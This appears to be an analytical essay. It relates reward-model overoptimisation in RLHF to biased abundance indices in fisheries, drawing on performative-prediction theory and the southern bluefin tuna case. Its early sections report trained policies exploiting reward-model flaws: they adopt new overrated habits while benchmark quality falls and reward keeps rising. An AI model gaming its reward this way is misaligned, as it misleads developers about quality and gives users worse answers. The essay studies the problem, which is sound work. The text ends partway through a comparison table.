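The counselling run with penalties ended 0.45 points above the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have recovered 0.30 of those points, but the run with penalties would still have scored higher. About half of the difference came from one of the five grading criteria, which covers natural wording and repeated formulas. The penalties mostly target unnatural and formulaic wording, so a large gain there is unsurprising, but scores on the other four criteria were also higher.

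The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmark, which could have favoured the new method. Two other language models graded the same conversations and found differences of 0.46 and 0.64 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single grader, although human experts might judge the conversations differently.

Baldo and colleagues then used the habits they had found to retrain the counselling reward model. They made about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's answers and added them to the roughly 30,000 original examples. In each new pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and scored highly on the old reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty.

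Training a policy against the new reward model again made benchmark scores rise and then fall while the reward kept increasing. Most of the habits that emerged differed from the earlier ones. Policy training favours whichever overrated habit raises the reward most, so correcting the reward model on one habit can lead the policy to adopt another. Training on multi-turn conversations did not prevent the decline either.

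This is good evidence that correcting known flaws is not enough, but weaker evidence against retraining on fresh human labels, because nobody made new judgements for the 15,000 pairs. The old reward model helped choose the preferred answers, so any habit that it overrated and that had no penalty was probably common among them, and the new pairs may have reinforced that habit. Wolf and colleagues had an independent judge label the new answers over several rounds, so each round could correct errors that nobody had identified.

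Policies learned to exploit both the old and the new reward model, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this to the developers. The old model scored 78.48% on held-out comparisons and the new one 78.61%.

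## Where does repeated retraining settle?

Wolf and colleagues still found some overoptimisation after four rounds of retraining. More rounds might remove the rest, or the reward model might stop changing while it is still wrong. The theory of *performative prediction* deals with this question for any model whose use affects its future training data.

### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges applicants more interest if its model rates them as risky. The higher interest makes them more likely to default, and the defaults become training data for the next model. The paper describes such effects with a *distribution map*, which matches each possible model to the data that using it would produce.

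A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that other model would itself produce. These can be different models. Suppose an event would happen 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. Starting from a forecast of 50%, retraining gives forecasts of 70%, 74% and 74.8%, and they keep approaching 75%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it matches the true chance. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though it overstates the true chance, because it raises that chance to 77%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

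Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, developers can retrain a model on the data it produces and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other model on the data each would produce.

In RLHF, the distribution map includes all of policy training and the labelling of the policy's answers. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, collecting new labels and retraining gives the same reward model back.

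### When does retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × L / γ < 1

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. L is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Changing the model by one unit therefore changes the gradient by at most ε × L, which moves the best-fitting parameters by at most ε × L / γ. If this ratio is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, and ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold.

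For guaranteed convergence, the model's influence on its data must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever.

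Wolf and colleagues point out that policy optimisation generally violates the condition on ε, because a small change in the reward model can change the best policy a lot. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often. With their KL penalty of 0.0001, moving one answer's score from 0.001 below the other's to 0.001 above it would raise that answer's share from 0.005% to 99.995%. Their actual policies trained for a limited number of steps, so they may have responded less sharply. The loss of a neural network also generally lacks the required curvature. Convergence is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

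Repeated retraining can go wrong, as the earlier example shows, where the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a constant, *a*. The table continues that example for four rounds with unlimited accurate labels, restarting the policy each round with a KL penalty of 0.23. It shows the share of medium-length answers, which judges like best.

| Round | a, newest pairs only | Medium answers | a, all pairs pooled | Medium answers |
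|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 45% | 0.35 | 45% |
| 2 | −0.35 | 18% | 0.00 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 11% | 0.11 | 51% |
| 4 | −0.89 | 2% | 0.12 | 51% |

The reward model is stable at a = 0.12, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged. But if each retraining uses only the newest pairs, a small deviation from this value roughly doubles and changes sign each time, so the reward model swings further and further between "longer is better" and "shorter is better". Pooling new pairs with earlier ones damps the swings because each new batch is a smaller part of the data.

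A stronger KL penalty also helps, since it makes the policy respond less to the reward model. With a penalty of 1, the reward model settles near a = 0.24 even when trained on just the newest pairs, though the policy then writes medium answers only 48% of the time. Similarly, *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) proves that repeated policy optimisation with a regularisation penalty converges if the environment changes smoothly enough with the policy.

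Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a guarantee that requires no limit on how much the model influences the data. It applies to a mixture that picks a model at random from all rounds of training. The mixture approaches stability if the training method's average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data, which resembles pooling, meets this condition under suitable assumptions about the loss. However, the guarantee does not cover the final model, which is the one a developer would normally use.

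The reward models in the four-round experiment did not swing like the one in the table, even when trained on only the newest labels. They could represent far more than a preference for length, so each new batch of labels probably contradicted the one before it less.

### A stable reward model can be stably wrong

The pooled reward model in the table has settled, but it still scores worthless long answers above medium ones. Further rounds would leave the policy writing medium answers 51% of the time. With the same KL penalty, a reward model that scored each length correctly would raise that to 98%. Developers who saw only that the reward model had stopped changing might conclude that the model was finished.

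Retraining can even converge to the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with an example that has one parameter, θ. Suppose that θ can range from −1 to 1, that using the model always produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and that the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The best fit to any data point is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model converges to zero. But the loss on the data the model itself produces is

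θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²

The loss is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at θ = −1 and θ = 1. The convergence condition holds because the ratio is 0.75, but retraining converges to θ = 0, where the loss is highest. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the difference in loss between the stable model and the best models would grow from 0.25 to 25.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak enough and the loss doesn't change too fast with the data. Miller and colleagues point out that this limit on the distance is too loose to be informative in many settings, as it is here.

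Performative optimality would be a poor goal for a reward model in any case. Wolf and colleagues define the optimal reward model as the one with the lowest prediction loss on the answers it brings about, but developers want good answers even when the verdicts on them are hard to predict. If a policy writes only equally excellent answers, either answer in a pair is equally likely to win, and the average loss is at least 0.69. If half its answers are excellent and half are terrible, with a reward gap of 6, the winner is obvious in half the pairs and the loss can fall to about 0.36. Minimising the loss would therefore favour the reward model that led to the worse policy.

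### When labels follow the current predictions

In the length example, every label is accurate and only the mix of answers changes. The labels can also depend on the reward model, for example if the policy learns to make answers the reward model scores highly more persuasive to judges. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can recover a correct ranking even when this influence is strong.

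Hardt assumes that the average label for each answer is

α × signal + β × current prediction

The *signal* is a part of the label that doesn't depend on the model, such as an answer's quality. The number α sets its strength and β sets the strength of the feedback (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which pulls predictions towards zero. The best prediction is therefore the average label divided by 1 + δ:

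next prediction = (α × signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

Setting the next prediction equal to the current one gives the point where retraining settles:

α × signal / (1 + δ − β)

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The table shows an answer with a signal of 1 and an initial prediction of zero.

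| α | β | δ | Predictions after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.20, 0.34, 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.95 | Never: it grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.23 | 0.40 |

The predictions have the wrong scale, but they rank the answers correctly because every answer's signal is multiplied by the same factor. Errors in the first model also fade, because only the model's own predictions carry them into new labels. If β is 0.9 and δ is zero, 66% of the initial error remains after four rounds, and it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of it.

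The scale still affects policy training. Multiplying every score by 0.4 has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty 2.5 times stronger. Developers could offset this if they knew the factor. Hardt also analyses a method that rescales the whole set of predictions to a fixed size after each round. The predictions' ranking converges to the signal's for any positive β, but more slowly as the feedback gets stronger.

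The result extends to the kind of labels reward models use. If the log-odds of a verdict, rather than the average label, equal the signal plus feedback, retraining with the logistic loss follows the same equation with δ = 0. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are the difference in reward, so the theorem could apply to preference pairs. But the simple formula for the penalty holds only for squared error.

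### How feedback can reverse a ranking

Retraining is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if β is the same for all answers. Suppose α is 1 and δ is zero. Answer A has a true value of 1, and its labels don't depend on the reward model, perhaps because judges can easily check it. Answer B has a true value of 0.8 and a feedback strength (β) of 0.5.

| Round | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
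| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.6 |

The first reward model ranks the answers correctly, but every later one reverses the order. If the reference policy writes each answer half the time and the KL penalty is 0.5, the optimal policy writes B 77% of the time under the final scores, compared with 40% under the true values.

A penalty can restore the order, because it weakens the feedback more than the difference in signal. With δ = 1, the scores settle at 0.50 for A and 0.53 for B, which is still the wrong order. With δ = 2, they settle at 0.33 and 0.32. The order is right, but the gap is so small that errors in the labels could easily hide it. In this example the penalty has to exceed 1.5, and developers who don't know the feedback strengths can't calculate that threshold.

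They might be able to estimate those strengths from the reward model's past scores. B's score rises by 0.4 in the second round and by 0.2 in the third. With no penalty, the feedback strength is the second change divided by the first, or 0.5. Subtracting the feedback from the second score gives B's true value, 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Hardt proves that this works for each answer separately, even before retraining has converged. But the method requires precise scores because it divides one small difference by another. If each score had a standard error of 0.1, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the second change is only 0.2. The method also fails if the signal or the feedback strength changes between rounds, which is likely if each new policy is more persuasive than the last.

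### Do preference data meet the assumptions?

Hardt's theorem allows the mix of answers to change in almost any way, provided that every kind of answer stays in the data (the *shared support* assumption). A real dataset can violate this assumption when comparisons with a disfavoured answer become so rare that none are collected. The reward model's score for that answer would then depend on what it has learned from other answers, and an early mistake might never be corrected.

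The theorem also assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent the right prediction for every answer. Under these conditions, the mix of answers doesn't matter, because the best prediction for one answer doesn't depend on how often the others appear. The length example breaks the second condition, and its retraining fails even without feedback in the labels.

Real labels also may not respond in the assumed form. Judges see answers from a policy trained on the reward model's score, not the score itself. Whether the policy learns a persuasive trick may depend on luck and how long it trains, and its influence on the labels could jump from nothing to a large value once it learns one. Users may also remember earlier versions of a product and react differently to the same answer later. No published experiment has measured α and β for a reward model trained on human preferences.

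Even if all the assumptions hold, the signal includes everything in the labels that doesn't depend on the model, so it may not measure quality. If judges always give lists an extra half point, that bias is part of the signal and retraining will preserve it. When a model grades itself without outside information, however, its labels may contain no independent signal to recover.

Adding some human labels would provide one. Hardt analyses a language model trained on a mixture of real text and its own output, and the same equation applies to a reward model that supplies some of its own labels. If 10% of each round's labels are human and the reward model generates the rest from its own predicted probabilities, each round removes 10% of the remaining error relative to the human labels, so 35% is left after ten rounds. If developers instead add each round's labels to a pool that starts with one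 batch of the same size, and retrain on the whole pool, 81% is left. Pooling helped in the length example because all the labels there were accurate, but here most of the old labels repeat the model's earlier mistakes.

### What can developers estimate from finite data?

With a limited number of labels, each round adds random error. The erroneous reward model then influences the next round's data, so the error partly carries over. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive how it accumulates. For a model with one parameter, the equation is

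next variance = g² × current variance + new sampling variance

where g is how much the next model changes when the current one changes by one unit. With g at 0.57, the total variance eventually reaches 1.5 times the sampling variance of a single round. A developer who analysed only the latest batch would report a standard error about 18% too small.

The method was tested on simulated loans, where a model's predictions changed which borrowers applied. Each simulation ran 10,000 times, and the table shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the stable model's parameter.

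| Method | Weak feedback | Strong feedback (g = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| Train once, ignoring feedback | 82.0% | 4.4% |
| Retrain, but count only the latest round's error | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Retrain and count inherited error | 95.2% | 96.6% |

Repeated retraining made the largest difference, because a single round estimates only the next model, not the final one. Accounting for inherited error mattered only when feedback was strong.

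The team also studied a small router that sends each question to a language model's fast or slow mode. For each question, the current router helped generate five candidate answers, and the mode that produced the best one became a training label. This resembles a policy shaping its own training data, except that a fixed score replaced human judges. With 10,000 questions per round, the interval from a single round contained the stable router 84.9% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the full method after 55 rounds.

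These intervals measure uncertainty about the stable model, not how accurate that model is. In the loan simulation, the model predicts a 50% chance of default for borrowers with a risk score of zero, whatever its parameter, but their true chance is 27%. A narrow, valid interval for the stable parameter would not reveal this error.

The method would also be hard to use on a reward model. It requires an estimate of how the data respond to changes in the parameters, which the team obtained either from a known formula or by slightly changing one parameter at a time and collecting new data. The router had only five parameters, whereas a reward model can have billions, and testing each change would require training another policy. Developers might estimate the response for a few important quantities, such as the weight on length, but the proofs don't cover that shortcut.

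### When the world changes too

Prompts and preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model each round's data as a mixture of data that respond to the model and outside data that don't. If a share m of the data comes from outside, the convergence condition becomes

(1 − m) × ε × L / γ < 1

A ratio of 1.5 would be too high without outside data, but it falls to 0.75 if half the data come from outside. Developers could therefore make retraining more stable by including a fixed set of comparisons in every round. The reward model would then settle at a compromise between the fixed answers and the policy's own. A reward model too simple to fit both could be less accurate on the answers the policy writes.

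If the outside data keep changing, the stable model moves and retraining has to follow it. If it moves by one unit per round, the model in use can stay up to 4 units away with a ratio of 0.75, and up to 2 units away with a ratio of 0.5. Lee and Zrnic found both effects in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, some of whose details changed in response to the model. A larger share of outside data kept the model closer in performance to the stable one when those data stayed fixed, but made it worse when they changed at random each round.

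## Which corrections have worked in fisheries?

The cheapest correction uses records that managers already have. Some others require scientists to collect their own data, and some require managers to choose quota rules that still work when the data are wrong.

### Separating the fish from the boats

To *standardise* catch rates, scientists fit a regression that separates changes in the number of fish from changes in how boats fished:

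log(catch rate) = year effect + vessel effect + gear effect + place effect + season effect

The year effects then serve as the index of abundance. Suppose two boats fish the same ground for two years, and boat B is twice as efficient as boat A.

| | Boat A | Boat B | Total catch ÷ total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 tonnes per hour for 800 hours | 4 tonnes per hour for 200 hours | 2.4 |
| Year 2 | 1 tonne per hour for 200 hours | 2 tonnes per hour for 800 hours | 1.8 |

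Each boat's catch rate halves, but the overall rate falls by only 25% because boat B, the better boat, does most of the fishing in the second year. The regression gives boat B an effect of log 2 and the second year an effect of log 0.5, so it correctly estimates that half the fish are gone.

This works because both boats fished in both years. If boat A had fished only in the first year and boat B only in the second, each would have recorded 2 tonnes per hour, and the regression could not have shown whether the stock was stable or had halved while boat B was the better boat. Each boat must also stay equally good at catching fish. If both had installed sonar that raised their second-year catches by 20%, the estimated decline would have been 40% instead of 50%.

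Hoyle, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment*, reviewed good practice in 16 areas of this modelling. They point out that vessel effects can account for new boats replacing old ones, but that records rarely show when a boat got new equipment or when its crew learned to use it.

Some common choices can put back the bias that standardisation is meant to remove. One is to discard trips that caught nothing. If the share of trips that find fish drops from 80% to 40%, and the average catch on those trips drops from 5 tonnes to 3, the average across all trips falls by 70%, from 4 tonnes to 1.2. An analyst who kept only the successful trips would see a 40% decline. Another choice is to limit the analysis to a core fleet of long-serving boats. This makes the data more consistent, but experienced skippers may be best able to keep their catches up as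 fish decline.

Analysts also have to decide whether a variable affects how many fish there are or how easily boats catch them. If warmer water reduces the number of young fish, but analysts assume temperature affects only catchability, the regression will remove a real decline from the index.

Estimating one year effect for all zones can mislead when trends differ between them. Suppose density falls from 10 to 2 in a northern zone covering 90% of the area and stays at 10 in the south. With equal numbers of records from both zones, the regression averages the two changes on a logarithmic scale, which gives a decline of 55% when the true decline is 72%. Hoyle and colleagues therefore recommend predicting a catch rate for every zone and year, multiplying it by the zone's area and adding up the results for each year.

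Standardisation takes little effort and is clearly better than using raw catch rates when the records describe what changed. Evidence from real fisheries is harder to interpret. For example, joint analyses of several countries' records for Atlantic tropical tunas reduced conflicts between the data in stock assessments, but data that agree can still share an error.

### Filling in the places nobody fished

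A *spatial model* estimates the density of fish in every cell of a map, including cells without records, by assuming that nearby cells tend to be similar. In a simple version with one fished cell, the model predicts another cell's difference from the average by multiplying the fished cell's difference by the correlation between the two cells. If the fished cell has 50% more fish than average, the model predicts 40% more for a neighbour with a correlation of 0.8, but only 5% more for a distant cell with a correlation of 0.1. The prediction for cells far from the boats stays close to the average even if the fish there have disappeared.

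This is a likely reason such models understated changes in abundance when the simulated skipjack fleet described earlier expanded or contracted greatly. Ducharme-Barth and colleagues also tested whether the models could account for improving boats by adding three waves of new vessels to the simulated fleet, each more efficient than the last. The models could generally distinguish better boats from more fish, though with somewhat more biased estimates, unless the fleet's range also changed too much. That result is optimistic because the models had the correct list of vessel and gear traits. About 30% of the 4,800 model runs failed.

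Adding environmental data did not reliably help. *Testing robustness of CPUE standardization* (Forrestal et al., 2018) examined this using simulated longline catches with known population trends. In one scenario, managers closed all waters south of 20°N for the same three months every year. The records for those months then lacked the warm waters where skipjack are most common, so the model learned the wrong relationship with temperature and its estimates became much worse. According to Hoyle and colleagues, tests with this simulator generally favoured including environmental variables, but the results depended on how each analyst included them.

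Ducharme-Barth and colleagues then applied their models to more than a million daily records from Japanese pole-and-line boats. The corrected index was roughly flat and close to the raw catch rates. That could mean there was little to correct, or that the records didn't include the improvements that mattered.

Some newer models also estimate how fishers choose where to fish, usually on the assumption that places without boats have almost no fish. That assumption may be reasonable when a stock is shrinking into its best habitat, but not when boats avoid an area because it is closed or too far from port.

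### Models with changing catchability

Scientists can also let catchability change from year to year, but the model then needs information beyond catch rates. A catch rate is the product of catchability and abundance, so if both can vary freely, any history of abundance fits the data.

A short, intense fishing season is one source of estimates of stock size. Suppose boats take 200 tonnes from an enclosed bay, and their catch rate falls from 10 to 8. If the catch rate is proportional to abundance, they took 20% of the stock, so the bay held 1,000 tonnes before the season. But if the catch rate is proportional to the square root of abundance (β = 0.5), the same drop means 36% of the fish are gone, and the bay held only 556 tonnes. The method therefore works best for animals that stay in one place and do not gather again after fishing.

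Another approach is to estimate β as part of the stock assessment. Hicks (2013), in *The utility of catch-per-unit-effort*, tested this on simulated stocks. The estimates were mostly right on average but varied widely, so a single estimate could be far off. Giving the model a likely range for β made the estimates more consistent, but more biased if the range was wrong.

A suitable range is hard to take from other fisheries. Hicks analysed four stocks of orange roughy, a long-lived deep-sea fish, and estimated an 83% chance that catch rates in another orange roughy fishery would show hyperdepletion. Cod and flatfish usually show the opposite, so applying their β to orange roughy would probably increase the error.

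When nobody knows how quickly fishing power has grown, Hoyle and colleagues recommend running the assessment with several plausible growth rates. They advise against the common practice of splitting a series of catch rates in two when a new technology arrives, unless another reliable index covers the gap. Splitting the series gives each half its own catchability. If catch rates are 2 tonnes per hour both before and after the split, the model can fit them equally well with twice as many fish after the split or half as many, and errors elsewhere in the model may determine which estimate it produces.

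### Surveys with randomly placed stations

An independent survey doesn't rely on fishers' choices. Scientists typically divide the region into zones, pick random stations in each, and fish every station with the same gear for the same length of time. They then multiply the average density in each zone by the zone's area.

Suppose a survey finds 0.1 tonnes of fish per square kilometre in a zone of 8,000 square kilometres and 1 tonne per square kilometre in a zone of 2,000. The total is 800 + 2,000 = 2,800 tonnes. If boats fished only in the richer zone, an estimate that applied their catch records to the whole region would give 10,000 tonnes. Even if the survey net catches half the fish in its path, the trend across surveys is correct as long as that share stays the same.

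A survey's main expense is ship time, which limits the number of stations. Fish are clumped, so catches vary a lot between stations. If their standard deviation is twice the mean, 100 stations give a standard error of 20% of the mean, and reducing it to 10% takes 400 stations. A survey that is unbiased over many years can therefore still be badly wrong in a single year. An unusually high survey result in 1986 contributed to the overestimate of northern cod.

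In the two southern California bass fisheries, surveys revealed a decline that anglers' catch rates had hidden. Erisman and colleagues recommend giving catch rates little weight where independent data are available. But they published their comparison only after the catch rates had collapsed too, so the comparison is evidence that the surveys measured the decline better, but it doesn't show that they led to better decisions in time.

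Survey estimates from random stations within zones also assume that the distribution of fish stays consistent over time, as Levy, Legault and colleagues (2025) point out in *A spatial modeling approach for evaluating impacts of climate-driven species movement*. As the climate changes, fish may move out of the surveyed area or into zones with few stations. Budget cuts can make this worse. Removing stations at random adds noise, but dropping the deepest or most distant zone can bias the trend if fish move there.

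Trawl nets snag on rocky reefs, so some surveys use hooks instead. Kuriyama, Branch and colleagues, in *Investigating three sources of bias in hook-and-line surveys*, simulated such surveys on a grid of 900 sites with 20,000 to 200,000 fish. Each survey used 75 hooks at each of up to 100 sites, chosen either at random or with a higher chance for sites with more fish. The table shows the results for 50 sites.

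| Distribution of fish | Choice of sites | β | Implied catch rate when 10% of the fish are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even | Random | 0.64 | 23% |
| Fairly even | More often where fish are dense | 0.64 | 23% |
| Very patchy | Random | 0.39 | 41% |
| Very patchy | More often where fish are dense | 0.18 | 66% |

Catch rates were hyperstable in every scenario, meaning they fell more slowly than the fish population, even when sites were chosen at random. This happened because hooks fill up where fish are plentiful. Choosing sites where fish were dense made hyperstability much worse for species that live in patches. In that case, using 150 hooks per site reduced the typical error by about 30% and using 600 reduced it by about 60%, but some bias remained. The surveys also underestimated a species when a more aggressive one took the hooks first.

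Choosing dense sites also had an advantage. Fish that live in patches are often absent from random sites, so the results of random surveys vary widely. With 20 sites, a survey of dense sites could detect a decline once the stock had fallen to 30% of its original size, while a survey of random sites could not detect one until the stock had fallen to 10%. With 100 sites, the random survey did slightly better, detecting a decline at 70% of the original size, compared with 60% for the dense survey. A small survey may therefore be better at detecting a decline if it is biased toward dense sites, but it will understate the size of the decline.

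A real hook-and-line survey in southern California resembles the biased version, because charter captains helped choose its sites. Its catch rates for bocaccio, a rockfish, fell and later rose, and managers declared the stock rebuilt in 2017. The agreement between the survey and the stock assessment is encouraging, but the two are not fully independent, because the assessment used data from the survey.

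### Testing a quota rule before using it

Managers can also look for a quota rule that works despite imperfect data. In *management strategy evaluation*, scientists simulate a stock whose true size they know and generate catch rates or survey results with realistic errors. They then apply the assessment and the quota rule to those data. The simulated boats take the quota, the remaining fish reproduce, and the cycle repeats for simulated decades. The scientists test each rule on many versions of the stock and the data, and weigh its catches against the risk of depletion.

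An example shows why this can be more useful than testing the index alone. Suppose a stock weighs 100 tonnes when unfished, and at B tonnes it produces 0.3 × B × (1 − B/100) tonnes of new fish a year. Fishing has already reduced the stock to 50 tonnes. The rule changes the quota in proportion to the catch rate, so a 10% fall in the catch rate lowers the quota by 10%.

| First quota | Catch rate | Stock after 10 years | Long-term result |
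|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes | Proportional to abundance | 29 tonnes | Settles at 20 tonnes |
| 12 tonnes | Hyperstable (β = 0.5) | 17 tonnes | Gone in 17 years |
| 6 tonnes | Proportional to abundance | 58 tonnes | Settles at 60 tonnes |
| 6 tonnes | Hyperstable (β = 0.5) | 61 tonnes | Settles at 65 tonnes |

Hyperstability destroys the stock under the higher quota because the quota falls too slowly, but it helps slightly under the lower quota because the quota also rises too slowly as the stock recovers.

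Taylor, Ortiz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of non-linear relationships between CPUE and abundance*, found something similar for porbeagle sharks in the northeast Atlantic. The only index likely to be available in future comes from Spanish longliners that catch porbeagle by accident, and nobody knows its β. The team retested 20 rules that had passed earlier tests, using values of β from 0.25 to 4. Five failed to run properly with the new data.

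Rules that adjusted the quota directly from the index performed almost equally well at every β. Some of them change the quota only when the index leaves its historical range. Catches also started at 15–20% of a reference yield, which kept the stock large whatever the index did. The rules' consistent performance was therefore partly due to light fishing and might not hold in a heavily fished stock.

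Rules that first estimated stock size with a simple population model were more sensitive and generally worked best when β was close to 1. For β between 0.5 and 2, they still had a more than 75% chance of keeping the spawning stock above 20% of its unfished level.

Hicks used the same approach to test whether managers should estimate β at all, given how unreliable the estimates are. Estimating it reduced the risk to the stock when catch rates were hyperstable. It increased the risk when they showed hyperdepletion, but the stock was typically still in better condition than in the hyperstable cases. Long-term catches were similar either way, so estimating β protected the stock in the more dangerous cases with little loss of catch.

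Management strategy evaluation takes years of specialist work, and it can test a rule only against problems that someone has thought to simulate. It is still in use, however. The *JMWG Benchmark Meeting Report 2026* (2026) describes how the South Pacific's fisheries organisation, SPRFMO, is preparing to evaluate rules for jack mackerel, including by reviewing which abundance indices to use.

### Counting tuna by their DNA

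The southern bluefin tuna fishery is the best practical test of these ideas because managers changed both their data and their quotas. Several countries fish this large, long-lived species under the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT).

In 2006, a review of Japanese fish markets suggested that longliners had for many years caught far more southern bluefin than they reported. The size of the fish that Australian boats transferred to farms was also in doubt. These problems affected the catch totals and possibly the longline catch rates, which were the main index of abundance. If boats had reported 60% of their catch before 2006 and all of it afterwards, recorded catch rates would have risen by 67% even if the number of fish had stayed the same.

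Scientists therefore looked for ways to count tuna that did not depend on logbooks. One is *gene tagging*. They catch two-year-old fish, take a small tissue sample from each and release them. A year later, they take samples from three-year-olds in the commercial catch and look for matching DNA:

number of young fish = fish released × fish checked / matches

If they release 3,000 fish, check 15,000 a year later and find 20 matches, there were about 2.25 million fish of that age. With so few matches, the standard error is about 22%.

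Estimates from ordinary tags use the same formula but depend on fishers returning the tags, and CCSBT pays a reward for each one. If fishers returned only half the tags they found, the estimate would be twice what it should be. Gene tagging avoids this problem because scientists look for the matches themselves. It still assumes that the released fish mix with the others and survive equally well.

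It also needs three-year-olds to check, and these come from the catch, so data designed to be independent of fishing can still depend on it for samples. In 2026, CCSBT noted that Australia's purse seine catch had shifted mainly from three-year-olds to two-year-olds, which could make suitable samples harder to get.

Gene tagging counts young fish. To count adults, scientists use *close-kin mark–recapture*, which looks for parents and their offspring among the sampled fish. Every young tuna has two parents, so if there are N adults, the chance that a randomly chosen adult is a parent of a particular young fish is 2/N. Comparing every sampled adult with every sampled young fish therefore gives

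expected pairs = 2 × adults sampled × young fish sampled / N

Suppose scientists sample 5,000 adults and 5,000 young fish, which allows 25 million comparisons, and find 25 parent–offspring pairs. They would estimate 2 × 25 million / 25, or 2 million adults. If there were 1 million adults, they would expect 50 pairs.

The formula doesn't use fishing hours, so better boats do not bias the result just by catching more fish. The samples can come from commercial catches, but differences between adults can bias the estimate. Suppose half the adults are large, and large adults have three times as many offspring as small ones and are three times as likely to be sampled. The scientists would then find 25% too many pairs and underestimate the number of adults by 20%. They use the age and size of the sampled fish to correct for this.

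In 2016, Bravington, Grewe and Davies of Australia's science agency CSIRO reported 45 parent–offspring pairs among about 14,000 southern bluefin tuna. Their estimate of the number of adults was substantially higher and more precise than earlier ones.

### Why did southern bluefin recover?

The commission cut the total quota from about 15,000 tonnes in 2006 to about 11,800 in 2007 and 9,400 in 2010–2011. In 2011 it adopted its first quota rule tested by management strategy evaluation. The current rule, from 2019, combines longline catch rates with gene tagging and close-kin data.

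Assessments put the spawning stock at about 5% of its unfished level in 2011, 13% in 2017 and 20% in 2020. CCSBT gives 23% for 2023 and 28% for 2026. The first figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones because the measure changed. According to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025), the scientists have used *total reproductive output* since 2017, which counts fish of each age by how much they contribute to reproduction.

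Lower catches are the most likely cause of the recovery. The big quota cuts came before the tested rule, the close-kin estimate and gene tagging, so none of these can explain why fishing pressure first fell. Actual catches may have fallen more than the quotas if stricter monitoring stopped unreported fishing. Favourable conditions for young fish could also have contributed.

The close-kin study indicated that the stock had been less depleted than scientists thought, so part of the early rise in the estimates was probably a correction rather than growth in the stock. The new data also let managers check that the stock was growing before they allowed more fishing. The quota more than doubled to 20,647 tonnes for 2024–2026 while the estimates kept rising. Fishing mortality is now about 55% of the level that would produce the maximum sustainable yield.

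Southern bluefin is therefore good evidence that a stock can recover under a tested rule that uses several sources of data. It is weaker evidence that the new data were necessary, because equally low quotas based on catch rates alone might also have allowed the stock to grow. Not having the new data would probably have mattered later, when managers had to decide how quickly to raise the quota.

The rule's target is a 50% chance that reproductive output will exceed 30% of its unfished level by 2035. CCSBT now expects to meet this target by 2028 and has set a quota of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029. The 3,000-tonne increase is the largest the rule allows.

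The commission's scientists also check every year for *exceptional circumstances*, such as data outside the range they simulated when they tested the rule. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) reports the check for the 2025 meeting. The longline catch rate for 2025 was so high that the scientists declared exceptional circumstances in 2026. They kept their quota advice because catch rates were rising and they judged the risk to the stock to be low.

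A rising catch rate alone is weak evidence of more fish, because more efficient fishing could also raise it. Several catch-rate indicators for particular ages and fleets had not risen. But the scientists had calculated the quota in 2025, before the full year's catch rate was available, so the unusually high catch rate did not cause the quota increase. It could affect the next quota, and the next full assessment is not due until 2029. Until then, gene tagging and close-kin data can help show whether the high catch rate reflects more fish or more efficient fishing.

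## Which fisheries corrections carry over to reward models?

Fishery managers and AI developers both rely on an index that depends partly on what they want to measure and partly on how the data were produced. The table matches the parts of the two problems by analogy. Neither field has established these matches. The fisheries terms include *availability*, which Hoyle and colleagues define as the share of a stock that boats can reach and separate from catchability.

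| Fisheries | Reward models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | True quality of the policy's answers | Fishing shrinks a stock, but training can raise quality |
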